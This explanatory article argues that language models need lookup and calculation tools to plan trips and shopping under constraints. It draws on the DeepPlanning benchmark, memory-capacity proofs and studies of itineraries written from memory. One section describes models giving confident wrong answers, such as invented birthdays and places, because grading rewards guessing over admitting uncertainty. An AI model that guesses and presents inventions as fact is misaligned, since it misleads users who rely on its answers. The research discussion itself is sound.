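# Why language models need tools, not just memorised knowledge, to plan under real-world constraints

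## What is a constrained planning task, and what does it mean to ground it with tools?

A constrained planning task requires a set of linked choices that together satisfy several conditions. The standard example is planning a holiday, where the trains, hotel, sights and restaurants have to fit with each other and with the traveller's wishes and budget. Other examples are filling a shopping basket under a spending limit and fitting a week of meetings around other people's calendars. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will write an answer to any of these. Whether the answer would work depends mostly on details such as prices, opening hours, travel times and remaining seats, which the model either recalls from training or looks up.

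### How a model looks something up

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It estimates P(x_t | x_<t), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The estimate depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The weights stay fixed after training. The model's parametric knowledge of Nanjing is whatever it can state about the city from those weights alone.

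According to *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a model on its own has frozen knowledge, cannot act in the world, and is often unreliable at tasks as simple as adding numbers. The last limitation applies less to the strongest recent models than it once did. Tools are the usual remedy. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program outside the model, which the model uses by writing a function's name and its inputs.

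A tool call is a request that the model writes and other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model runs nothing itself. For a train search, a developer first gives the model a description of the search tool, including the inputs it needs. The model then writes a request with Hefei as the origin, Nanjing as the destination, and a date. A separate program runs the search and adds the list of trains to the model's input. When the model continues predicting text, it can copy the departure times from that list instead of recalling them.

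In the notation of Hallinan and colleagues, the model first samples text from P(s | q, T), where q is the user's request and T is the set of tool descriptions. After a call c returns a result r, the model samples from P(s′ | q, T, c, r). Both steps use the same weights and differ only in the text that the prediction depends on.

An agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, in a loop, until it produces a final answer. Each step of the loop is a turn, which can contain one tool call or several in parallel. For example, an agent can search for the outbound train and for hotels in the same turn, but it can't look up the fare for the ride between the station and the hotel until it knows which hotel.

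### A two-day trip to Nanjing

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepPlanning*, print a complete plan of the kind that such an agent produces. DeepPlanning is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in January 2026. The plan takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing, less than an hour away by fast train, and brings them home the next evening, with a birthday dinner in between. Here are some of its lines:

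| Time | Activity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 06:19–07:14 | Train G7798 to Nanjing South | 67 yuan per person |
| 07:44–07:56 | Car to the Orange Hotel, 8.3 km | 31 yuan per car |
| 08:42–10:30 | City wall at Taicheng | 30 yuan per person |
| 12:05–13:15 | Lunch at Nice Meeting You | 99 yuan per person |
| 17:00–18:30 | Birthday dinner at a teahouse | 294 yuan per person |
| Day 2, 09:00–12:30 | Nanjing Museum | free |
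| 12:35–13:45 | Lunch at Yichun Restaurant, 240 m away | 53 yuan per person |
| 17:48–18:39 | Train G3031 back to Hefei | 67 yuan per person |

The plan ends with an estimated total cost of 2,923 yuan: 613 for transport, 882 for two hotel rooms, 1,338 for meals and 90 for tickets. Getting this total right takes fourteen prices, each multiplied by the right quantity. Train fares are charged per person and the hotel per room per night, while a car costs the same for one passenger or three.

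Suppose only two seats remain on the 06:19 train, and the party has to take one that arrives two hours later. If every visit keeps its length, lunch on the first day moves from 12:05 to 14:05, and the plan now depends on whether the restaurant still serves at that hour. The free hour before the birthday dinner absorbs half of the delay, so dinner moves to 18:00. The agent could shorten a visit to recover the other hour, but the database gives a minimum length for each attraction, and a shorter visit counts as an error. If the later train costs more, the budget grows by three times the difference.

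A closed museum would disrupt the plan more, leaving three and a half hours of the second morning empty. Yichun Restaurant made sense because it is a short walk from the museum, so a replacement sight across town would probably mean a different lunch as well. The fares to the museum (21 yuan) and from lunch to the afternoon's stop (29 yuan) would both change. The museum is free, so a substitute with a 50-yuan ticket would add 150 yuan to the total. Moving the museum to the first day would displace something else, and the second day would still have to end in time for the 17:48 train home.

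### Explicit, implicit and global constraints

An explicit constraint is a condition the user states, such as a budget, a flight after seven in the morning, or a three-star hotel with a washing machine. An implicit constraint is one the user leaves unstated, which the planner must infer from common sense or find with a query. For a weekend in Nanjing, common sense is enough to know that three travellers need three seats, but most people would have to look up which day a museum closes. In the printed plan, the party reaches the Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and waits 23 minutes because of another implicit constraint, the museum's opening time.

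A global constraint, such as a limit on total cost or a ban on overlapping times, applies to the whole plan, so no single choice can satisfy it alone. Whether a constraint is global does not depend on whether the user states it. A spending limit is explicit and the rule that nobody can be in two places at once is implicit, but both are global.

Shopping shows why an agent can't reliably meet global constraints by choosing items one at a time. The instructions for DeepPlanning's shopping agent describe a coupon that takes 200 yuan off every 1,200 yuan spent across all brands. A basket of 1,190 yuan doesn't qualify. Replacing one item with a version that costs 20 yuan more brings the basket to 1,210 yuan, so the coupon applies and the buyer pays 1,010 yuan. An agent that picked the cheapest version of every item would never find that basket.

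*LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of language models in research on how people travel, makes a different distinction, between hard constraints, such as opening hours and budgets, and soft preferences, such as an interest in museums or a tolerance for walking. Code can check hard constraints far more easily than soft preferences. DeepPlanning partly avoids this problem by turning preferences into conditions that can be checked against a database, such as a request for the highest-rated restaurant nearby, though a plan that passes every check could still be dull.

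### The sandbox and its hidden conditions

The facts behind the Nanjing plan come from a sandbox, a fixed database with its own search tools, so every model works with the same trains and prices. For the travel tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected real data on popular Chinese cities from the booking service Fliggy, the map service Amap and web searches. There are 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version. Each task has its own database, with 7,708 records on average, which the agent can reach only through 9 tools. The tools search for trains, flights and hotels, suggest attractions and restaurants, return details such as opening hours, find a place's coordinates, and give the distance, time and cost of a road journey. Some tools depend on the output of others. The road tool accepts only coordinates, so the agent needs those of both the station and the hotel before it can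 find the cost of the 31-yuan ride.

The 120 shopping tasks are in English only and use invented products. Each task's database is much smaller, with about 171 records, but there are 15 tools for filtering and sorting products, estimating delivery times, and managing coupons and the cart. The user's request often leaves out details such as clothing size or delivery address. These are stored in a user profile, which the agent has to think to fetch.

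Zhang and colleagues built each task backwards from its solution. They began with a basic outline (for a trip, the two cities and the date) and added personal conditions from a prepared pool. Then they added conditions that can be discovered only through a query, such as a key attraction that closes on the planned day or a flight with too few tickets left. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained, and used a language model to turn the conditions into a conversational request. Human experts revised the wording and confirmed that a solution existed. Because the requests are synthetic, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ from what real users ask.

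DeepPlanning instructs its travel agent to take every fact in the plan from a tool result rather than guess. A hotel that exists in Nanjing but not in the database counts as an error, even if the model remembered it correctly. DeepPlanning is therefore a good test of how well agents plan when they have to look things up. But it doesn't measure how much worse they would plan from memory, because it has no closed-book condition, in which a model answers with no tools and no supplied material.

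### How code marks a plan

A language model first converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and an error in that conversion could in principle lower a good plan's score. Ordinary code then scores the plan. It runs 21 checks in eight groups, covering things such as opening hours, overlapping times, repeated restaurants and budget arithmetic. Each group earns 1/8 of a point if all its checks pass and nothing otherwise, and the sum is the commonsense score. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets every condition in the user's request and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are 1. DeepPlanning calls the share of fully correct plans "case accuracy", and the general term is the full-plan success rate.

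If an otherwise perfect plan contains one addition error, giving the total as 2,823 yuan instead of 2,923, its commonsense score falls to 7/8, or 0.875. The composite score, which averages this with a second score that is still 1, is 0.94. Case accuracy, which counts only perfect plans, is 0. This strictness makes sense for travel, where one impossible connection can ruin the rest of the trip, but it also gives a harmless error the same weight as a night without a hotel. On the leaderboard of Qwen's *DeepPlanning* site, updated in March 2026, the best model produced perfect plans in only 61.5% of travel cases.

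For shopping, the code compares the agent's cart with the one correct cart. The match score is the share of the correct products that the agent found, and case accuracy again requires all of them. Both scores depend on the answer key, and in the March update Qwen corrected wrong answers to some of the shopping questions.

### Tools that supply facts and tools that calculate or check

Tool grounding means basing the facts and checks in a plan on results that tools return, instead of on parametric knowledge. Wang and colleagues distinguish perception tools, which collect information from the environment, computation tools, which compute a result, and action tools, which change the environment, as when an agent makes a booking. Perception tools such as a train search, a map or a price lookup supply the facts, while computation tools supply the checks. A calculator works out a total, and a validator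 tests a finished plan against a set of rules. A solver is a conventional program that searches for a solution to formally stated constraints, or shows that none exists. A single tool can both collect information and compute, as a search engine does when it fetches documents and ranks them.

Planning requires both looking up facts and calculating with them, and neither can replace the other. A model that is good at arithmetic still needs to find out when the Nanjing Museum opens. Even with an accurate timetable, it must also multiply fourteen prices by the right number of people, rooms and cars. If a solver starts from the wrong closing day, it can return a consistent plan that schedules a visit when the museum is closed.

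All 9 of DeepPlanning's travel tools supply facts, counting the road tool, which returns a route's stored length and cost. None of them adds up a budget or looks for overlapping times, so the model has to do that in its own text. A travel plan may therefore fail because the agent never looked up a fact or because it got a calculation wrong, and the reason can't be determined from case accuracy alone. In the shopping half, some tools also run checks. The tool that puts a product in the cart confirms that it is in stock, and the coupon tool tests whether the coupon applies and updates the cart's summary.

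Researchers need different experiments to measure how much tools help by supplying facts and how much they help by doing calculations. To test the effect of facts, they vary what the model can look up, or give it the facts directly, and compare the plans. To test the effect of calculation, they keep the facts the same and add a solver or a validator. A gain in one kind of experiment isn't evidence that the other kind of help works. For example, a solver may improve the plans of a model that already had every fare it needed, which wouldn't show that looking up fares helps.

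Gao and Wu review many studies of solvers and validators. In several systems, a language model translates the request into a formal statement and a solver then computes the itinerary. One such system, by Hao and colleagues, performed much better than agents that relied on prompting alone. Gundawar and colleagues instead added critics, modules that check a draft plan for violations, and also reported substantial improvements, though on simplified requests without rich preferences. The lack of rich preferences matters because a solver can only use what someone has written down as a rule. According to *TripScore* (2025), another travel benchmark, solver-based planners meet such rules at high rates but often struggle to capture a user's subtler preferences.

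## Why can a model's weights not hold the facts that a plan depends on?

The facts needed to plan the two-day trip to Nanjing differ in how well a model could learn them. The Nanjing Museum's opening time appears on many web pages and seldom changes. The distance from Nanjing South station to a particular Orange Hotel may appear on very few pages. The fare for train G7798 can change after a model's training ends, and the number of seats left changes with every booking.

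A model's memory can fail for four reasons: its weights have limited capacity, some facts are too rare in the training data to learn, others change after training, and some, such as today's price or the number of seats left, exist only at the moment of asking. A larger model has more capacity and can retain more of the facts that appeared only once or twice in training. Correcting an outdated fact requires newer training data, whatever the model's size. Neither a larger model nor newer data would supply the number of seats left this afternoon, because no training text could contain it.

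### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved how large a model must be to recall a given number of facts from its weights. They describe each fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. A travel fact has the same form: train G7798, fare, 67 yuan. A model without tools needs at least this many parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights):

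P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σ log₂|V_a|

Here |N| is the number of names, b is the number of bits that store each parameter, and |V_a| is the number of values that attribute a can take. The sum runs over all the attributes. The number of parameters required doubles when the number of names doubles.

The proof compares the number of parameter settings with the number of possible datasets. P parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bP) settings, and each setting produces one fixed set of answers. The number of possible descriptions of one name is the product of all the |V_a|, so the number of possible datasets for |N| names is that product raised to the power |N|. A model design that can store any of these datasets needs at least one setting for each, so 2^(bP) must be at least as large as the number of datasets. Taking logarithms and dividing by b gives the formula.

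The theorem assumes perfect recall and facts with no pattern, so every combination of values is possible. Real facts are more regular. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share a birthplace, address and occupation, smaller models could store the same number of facts. Taxi fares are also regular, since they depend mostly on distance, but a small museum's closing day is hard to infer from other facts.

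In practice a parameter also holds far less than b bits of knowledge. According to Houliston and colleagues, experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter across several model designs. At that rate a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Even at 100 bits for each of its roughly 7,700 records, the average DeepPlanning travel database would need less than a million bits. Capacity alone therefore can't explain why a model gets one trip wrong.

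Storage capacity matters more for a model that has to serve every traveller. Suppose a million hotels each set a price for each of the next 365 nights, and each price takes 10 bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 amounts. Storing those 3.65 billion bits at about two bits per parameter would take 1.8 billion parameters. That is almost a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model, and many of the prices would be wrong by the following week.

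### Why a model that queries has no such limit

Houliston and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can answer every question about such a dataset if it can query a database. It needs at most 8 layers and on the order of |A|² parameters, where |A| is the number of attributes. This bound doesn't depend on the number of names or values.

They proved this by describing a network that would work. Given the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?", the network matches the fixed phrases around the name and records which attribute they indicate. It writes the opening of a database request for a birthplace, then copies the name from the question, token by token. When the database returns "Germany", it copies that into the answer. Because the network only copies the name, it can handle another million names without more parameters. It does need more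 parameters for each new attribute, because it must have somewhere to record it. The network's width grows in proportion to the number of attributes, |A|, so its tables of weights, which are roughly width by width, grow with |A|².

The proof assumes that the database is correct, that questions follow distinct fixed templates, and that questions and answers stay below some maximum length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The facts still take up space in a database that somebody has to maintain. For a travel agent, the theorem suggests that adding a thousand hotels to the database doesn't require a larger model, though adding a new kind of search may.

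Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, on invented biographies. Each person had one of 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them, averaging over ten runs.

Models that answered from their weights needed roughly 5,171 parameters plus 8.14 per fact, or about 87,000 parameters for ten thousand facts. For models that could query a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. Below that point, these models memorised the training database instead of learning to query, and on a new database they did worse than a program that gives the same answer to every question. Above it, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen.

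The experiment gives a second estimate of capacity. The four attributes carry about 31.2 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. At 8.14 parameters per fact, that is just under 1 bit per parameter, about half of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. These models were tiny, and both estimates come from artificial biographies, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

### Facts too rare to learn

A model with spare capacity may still fail to learn a fact. Houliston and colleagues cite Kandpal and colleagues, who found that even large models do badly on facts that rarely appear in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may store a fact and still be unable to produce it when asked, unless the fact was stated in several different ways in the training data. A model is likely to have both problems with the check-in time of a small guesthouse if it appears in only one sentence on one website.

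Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model produces a wrong answer in such cases instead of no answer. They start with a base model, meaning a model that has only been through the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. Any such model can double as a judge of whether a statement is true: count the statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's errors as a writer depend on its errors as a judge:

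err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false. err_judge is the share of mistakes the judge makes on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text.

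Birthdays follow no pattern, so the judge can only guess at those of people who never appear in the training data. Its error rate is close to 1/2, and the first term is close to 1. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the second term is tiny. Training also pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is large, rescaling the probabilities would make the model fit its training text better. The model will therefore get most of these birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

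To estimate how many facts the training data lacks, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It takes the share of observations seen exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A larger model may memorise more of the birthdays that appear once, but it can't recover the estimated 20% that never appear.

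Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, although a further assumption about how probabilities are distributed removes that problem. The bound also applies only to facts without a pattern. A guesthouse's check-in time fits that description less well than a birthday does, since most check-in times fall in the afternoon and a guess will often be right.

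### Why models guess instead of leaving a blank

A finished product can still avoid false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train base models further, often to reduce false answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how people grade them.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a blank answer earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some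 level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average.

There is some evidence that models' guessing responds to incentives. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 factual questions that test what models can recall without tools. The research group Epoch AI also runs this test, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given no added instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that called the test a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. This shows that models respond to an instruction, but it doesn't show that grading during training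 caused the habit of guessing.

Travel benchmarks grade in much the same way. Under DeepPlanning's case accuracy metric, a plan that leaves a ticket price blank would presumably fail, just as a plan with the wrong price does. An agent with tools can look the price up instead, if it recognises that it needs to.

### Outdated facts and momentary facts

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A single date can be misleading. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The company's *Model cards* page shows that the card was last updated in September 2026. By then, the model's knowledge in those domains could have been more than a year and a half old, and users had no list of the domains affected. A plan could easily include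 a restaurant that closed in 2025.

Training new facts into a model's weights can reduce its general ability. Houliston and colleagues taught between 500 and 50,000 invented facts to existing models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters. They tracked general ability with HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. Scores fell as the models memorised more facts. The small models declined most, but even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database instead kept almost all of their general ability, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

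Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to finite capacity, but it seems more likely to come from interference, in which new training disturbs what the weights already encode. At 7.8 bits each, 50,000 facts take up about 390,000 bits, while the smallest model could hold some 270 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. A different training method might therefore do less harm. Memorising also has the advantage that the model can answer at once, without writing a query and waiting for the result.

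Retraining can't keep a model's knowledge of seat availability current. In Houliston and colleagues' theorem, each name and attribute has one fixed value, but the number of seats left on the 06:19 to Nanjing changes with every booking, so the model would need retraining each time. A large model may well have learned that early trains sell out before public holidays, which is useful for deciding when to book, but three travellers still need to know whether this train has three seats.

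Looked-up facts can also go out of date. A price may rise between the search and the payment, and an agent that spends ten minutes comparing hotels may find the cheapest one gone. A sandbox's data is fixed, so tests there slightly overstate how reliable lookups would be on a live booking site.

### How well models recall facts without tools

By late 2026 the best models could recall a great deal. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a closed-book test run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The test also gives a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. When the test appeared a year earlier, frontier models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis,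 2025). The scores understate the progress since then, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

A model that answers many questions correctly doesn't always decline the ones it can't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. A low rate is valuable for planning because a refusal, unlike a wrong answer, shows which facts to look up, but the plan still needs those facts from another source.

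Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models both without tools and with a search engine. Gemini 3 Pro did best on both parts, with 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search. On SimpleQA Verified, the same model scored 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The more telling results in the FACTS tests come from pairs of models in which one is a lighter version of the other:

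| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |

GPT-5 mini scores 40 points below GPT-5 from memory but only 10 points below it with search. This is roughly what Houliston and colleagues' theorems imply if GPT-5 mini has fewer parameters, because recalling facts takes far more parameters than writing a search query. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise found a strong relationship between size and closed-book accuracy among models with public weights. However, GPT-5 mini's low score from memory is partly due to caution. It declined to answer 68% of the memory questions and got about half of the rest right.

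The table doesn't show how much search improves a given model, because the two columns use different questions. For the memory part, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that had answers in Wikipedia and that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search part, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The search questions do allow a comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed all of them from memory and answered 60% correctly with a search engine. Some of the original failures may have been bad luck, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

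These scores are a poor guide to how many facts in a travel plan a model would get right. Test designers choose hard questions, and most of them are harder than a question about a famous museum's opening hours. But the memory part of FACTS covers only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, so it doesn't test live prices or seat availability.

### How small error rates add up

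A plan needs many facts to be right at once. If a model recalls each fact correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n facts right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per fact | All 20 facts right | All 40 facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% |

Twenty is a modest number of facts for a plan. The Nanjing plan depends on fourteen prices and four train times, as well as the museum's opening time. The table gives the chance that every fact is right. This is a stricter standard than whether the plan works, since a closing time that is wrong by half an hour may do no harm. Tests of whole plans written from memory directly measure how often the plans work.

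Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. One old timetable can make every departure time wrong, and a model that is vague about one hotel in a small town is probably vague about the restaurants too. If a model recalls 99% of facts about four cities in five and 79% of facts about the fifth, its average is still 95%, but it gets all 20 facts right in 66% of plans instead of 36%. This is because most of the errors are in plans for the fifth city, which almost always fail. If each plan's facts were either all right or all wrong, 95% of plans would have every fact right.

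Errors could also be spread evenly across plans. At 95% accuracy, every plan that depends on 20 facts would then contain exactly one mistake. However the errors are related, the chance that all the facts are right is at least 1 − n(1 − p). For 20 facts at 99% accuracy, this minimum is 80%, only slightly below the 82% in the table.

A high average accuracy can also hide one fact that the model has no way to know. If a plan depends on twenty facts, and the model recalls nineteen of them with 99% accuracy each but has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the train still has three seats, it gets all twenty right only 41% of the time. Perfect recall of the other nineteen would raise that to 50%.

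## What goes wrong when a model plans from memory alone?

A model that gets 95% of its facts right should still write many plans that fail. Researchers seldom test this directly by having a model write a whole plan without tools and checking it against the real world. Gao and Wu note that many travel planning systems combine the model with search engines, routing services or checking modules. Studies of those systems often provide little information about the model by itself. The few closed-book tests each check only one or two kinds of fact, such as whether the places exist or whether the traveller has time to fly between them, and none checks prices or seat availability.

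### Places that a map service can't find

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ITINERA*, had several models write one-day city walks in four Chinese cities without a database of places. They then looked for each place on a map service. This is the share they couldn't find:

| Model | Shanghai | Beijing | Qingdao | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.2% | 11.1% | 19.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 7.5% | 10.2% | 17.8% | 18.6% |
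| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Ernie-Bot 4.0 | 15.2% | 12.8% | 21.4% | 24.4% |

Some of the missing places may be real but listed on the map under another name, but the rates are still high enough to spoil many walks. If a walk has six stops and the errors are independent, all six of GPT-4's places would be on the map in about 60% of Shanghai walks but only 21% of Hangzhou walks. These are old models, and the best ones now recall far more.

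A newer study, *Embark Now* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), probably overstates how often models invent places, because it checks them against a small database. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, on multi-day trips to Beijing and Tianjin. Fewer than 70% of the places it named matched the database even when they accepted loose matches, and fewer than 50% matched under the threshold they considered reasonable. They interpret the rest as hallucinations. But their Beijing database has only 694 places, 390 of them for dining, and Beijing has vastly more restaurants than that. When GPT-4, an older model, was checked against a map service instead, only 11% of its Beijing places were missing. The two studies set different tasks, but it's hard to believe that DeepSeek-R1 invents places more than four times as often.

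Qi and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 planned the wrong number of days for 3.2% of the Beijing requests and 2.8% of the Tianjin ones. Each request states the number of days, so no database lookup would have prevented these errors.

### Flight times and opening hours

*Iti-Validator* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025) tested whether models know how long flights take. It asked three models to schedule trips through four, five or six cities, with 100 trips per model at each length. It then compared the schedules with flight durations from a commercial data service. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produced invalid schedules for 48% of the four-city trips and 76% of the six-city trips. GPT-4o-mini failed on at least 97% of trips at every length, and the small Llama 2 7B failed on all of them.

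These percentages are close to meaningless because the prompt and the checker used different time allowances. The prompt specified the minimum flight time plus one hour for the airport, but the checker required the flight time plus four hours. For a ten-hour flight, a model that followed the prompt exactly would allow eleven hours, and the checker would reject anything under fourteen. Such a model would therefore have failed on every trip, even with every flight time correct.

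Some of the individual errors are real, though. GPT-4o-mini allowed eight hours to get from Tokyo to Dubai, about three hours too few, and Llama 2 allowed five days to get from Paris to Tokyo. When Gadbail and colleagues asked for actual flights, the models made some up, including a direct flight from Surat in India to Doha.

The most quoted test involving opening hours comes from SEO Travel, a British marketing agency. It had ChatGPT write ten two-day itineraries for each of ten major cities, according to Travolution's *Survey finds ChatGPT itineraries to be 'riddled with inaccuracies'*. Travel News' *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray* (2024) reported that 90% of the itineraries had at least one error, 52% included a visit outside opening hours, and about a quarter recommended somewhere that had closed temporarily or for good. One itinerary scheduled breakfast at 8:00 at a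 Tokyo café that opens at noon.

The 90% figure counts itineraries with at least one error, so it doesn't mean that nearly everything in them was wrong. If an itinerary names fifteen places and ChatGPT has an independent 14% chance of getting each one wrong, about 90% of itineraries will contain a mistake. The test is from spring 2024, when some users could already have ChatGPT search the web, so it may not have been working from memory alone.

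### ROAM

Ye and Lin (2026), in *ROAM*, offer the most explicit diagnosis of why planners that rely on a prompt alone fail. They name three causes:

- **Spatial bias.** Models group attractions that texts mention together, so famous sights from distant districts end up on the same day.
- **Temporal blindness.** Models treat opening hours and travel times as loose suggestions, and routinely schedule a museum visit when the museum is closed.
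- **Knowledge staleness.** Fixed weights can't reflect the weather, closures or temporary events.

Their system, ROAM, leaves the language model to interpret the request and write up the result, while ordinary code does the arranging:

1. The model converts the request into structured conditions, such as preferred themes, places to avoid and daily start times.
2. A smaller model turns the request into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning. ROAM compares this with similar lists for the places in its database and keeps the closest matches.
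3. The code looks for clusters of places that all lie within 5 km of each other, then merges the clusters into one group per day.
4. A search algorithm looks for a short route through each day's group, using road distances. It treats a top-rated place as nearer than it is, by 0.3 times the group's average distance, but never as less than half its true distance away.
5. The code simulates the day. If the traveller would reach a place after closing time, it tries swapping that visit with a later one, for up to ten rounds, and drops any visit it can't fix.
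6. The model receives the finished schedule with opening hours, road distances and a weather forecast, and writes the itinerary.

A traveller can then ask for changes in plain language, and an agent reruns the relevant steps.

Ye and Lin compared ROAM with the bare model and with a version that retrieves places from the database but leaves the model to order them. All three used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test covered 36 requests for three-day trips in Fuzhou, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai, with a database of 510 places. These are the averages for the runs without rain:

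| Method | Places per plan | Weighted distance per leg |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 19.25 | 633 m |
| Retrieval only | 17.0 | 2,101 m |
| ROAM | 27.5 | 677 m |

The distance measure counts a metre by car as 0.16 metres on foot, and a metre by bicycle as 0.32.

ROAM's headline 3.1-fold improvement in routes is relative to the retrieval-only version. The bare model's routes were slightly shorter than ROAM's. Ye and Lin attribute this to the bare model planning fewer places per day, but the measure is an average per leg, and adding stops within the same area would normally shorten the legs. The gap was wider on sightseeing requests, where legs averaged 735 metres for the bare model and 993 for ROAM. The experiment is therefore little evidence that planning from memory produces routes that zigzag across the city.

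ROAM fitted in more places than the bare model, but that isn't obviously good. In Shanghai it planned 33 places in three days, or eleven a day. At its default of an hour per visit, that leaves one hour of a twelve-hour day for all the travel. The bare model's six or so places a day seem better suited to a holiday.

The claim about closed museums matters most for planning, but Ye and Lin never measured it for a language model working alone. They report that without the repair step, about 30% of visits would start after closing time. They got this figure by switching off part of ROAM, so it shows how a route optimiser performs when it doesn't account for closing times. A language model may do better, since it may well have memorised that museums tend to close around five, or it may do worse.

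ROAM's standard is also lenient. A visit passes if the traveller arrives even a minute before closing time. The database stores one opening interval per place, so it can't represent a museum that closes on Mondays. Ye and Lin didn't measure staleness directly either. They repeated some requests with a rainy forecast, but none of their six metrics records whether a plan avoided outdoor sights. They ran each request once and acknowledge that they can't report statistical significance.

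The experiment tests only the geographical part of the diagnosis on a bare model, and there the bare model did about as well as the optimiser. All three parts of the diagnosis may still be right.

### A hot spring that doesn't exist

In September 2025, tourists started asking Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in the small Tasmanian town of Weldborough, for directions to the local hot springs. The town has no hot springs, and the nearby river is so cold that prospectors wear wetsuits to work in it. Probert was soon getting about five calls a day, with two or three people arriving in person, according to *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026). One group of 24 drivers from the mainland took a detour to find the springs (Euronews, 2026).

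The source was an AI-generated blog post on a tour company's website. The owner had outsourced his marketing and normally checked each post, but this one went up while he was abroad. The post recommended the invented springs alongside Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which are real. A reader who looked up Hastings and found that it existed might easily have trusted the other recommendation.

The case shows that an invented place can get into published travel advice and that people will drive to it. It can't show how often this happens, because successful trips rarely make the news. It's also weak evidence about closed-book planning, because the text was a marketing article, not an itinerary that a traveller had requested, and Ralphs' report doesn't establish whether the software that wrote it could search the web.

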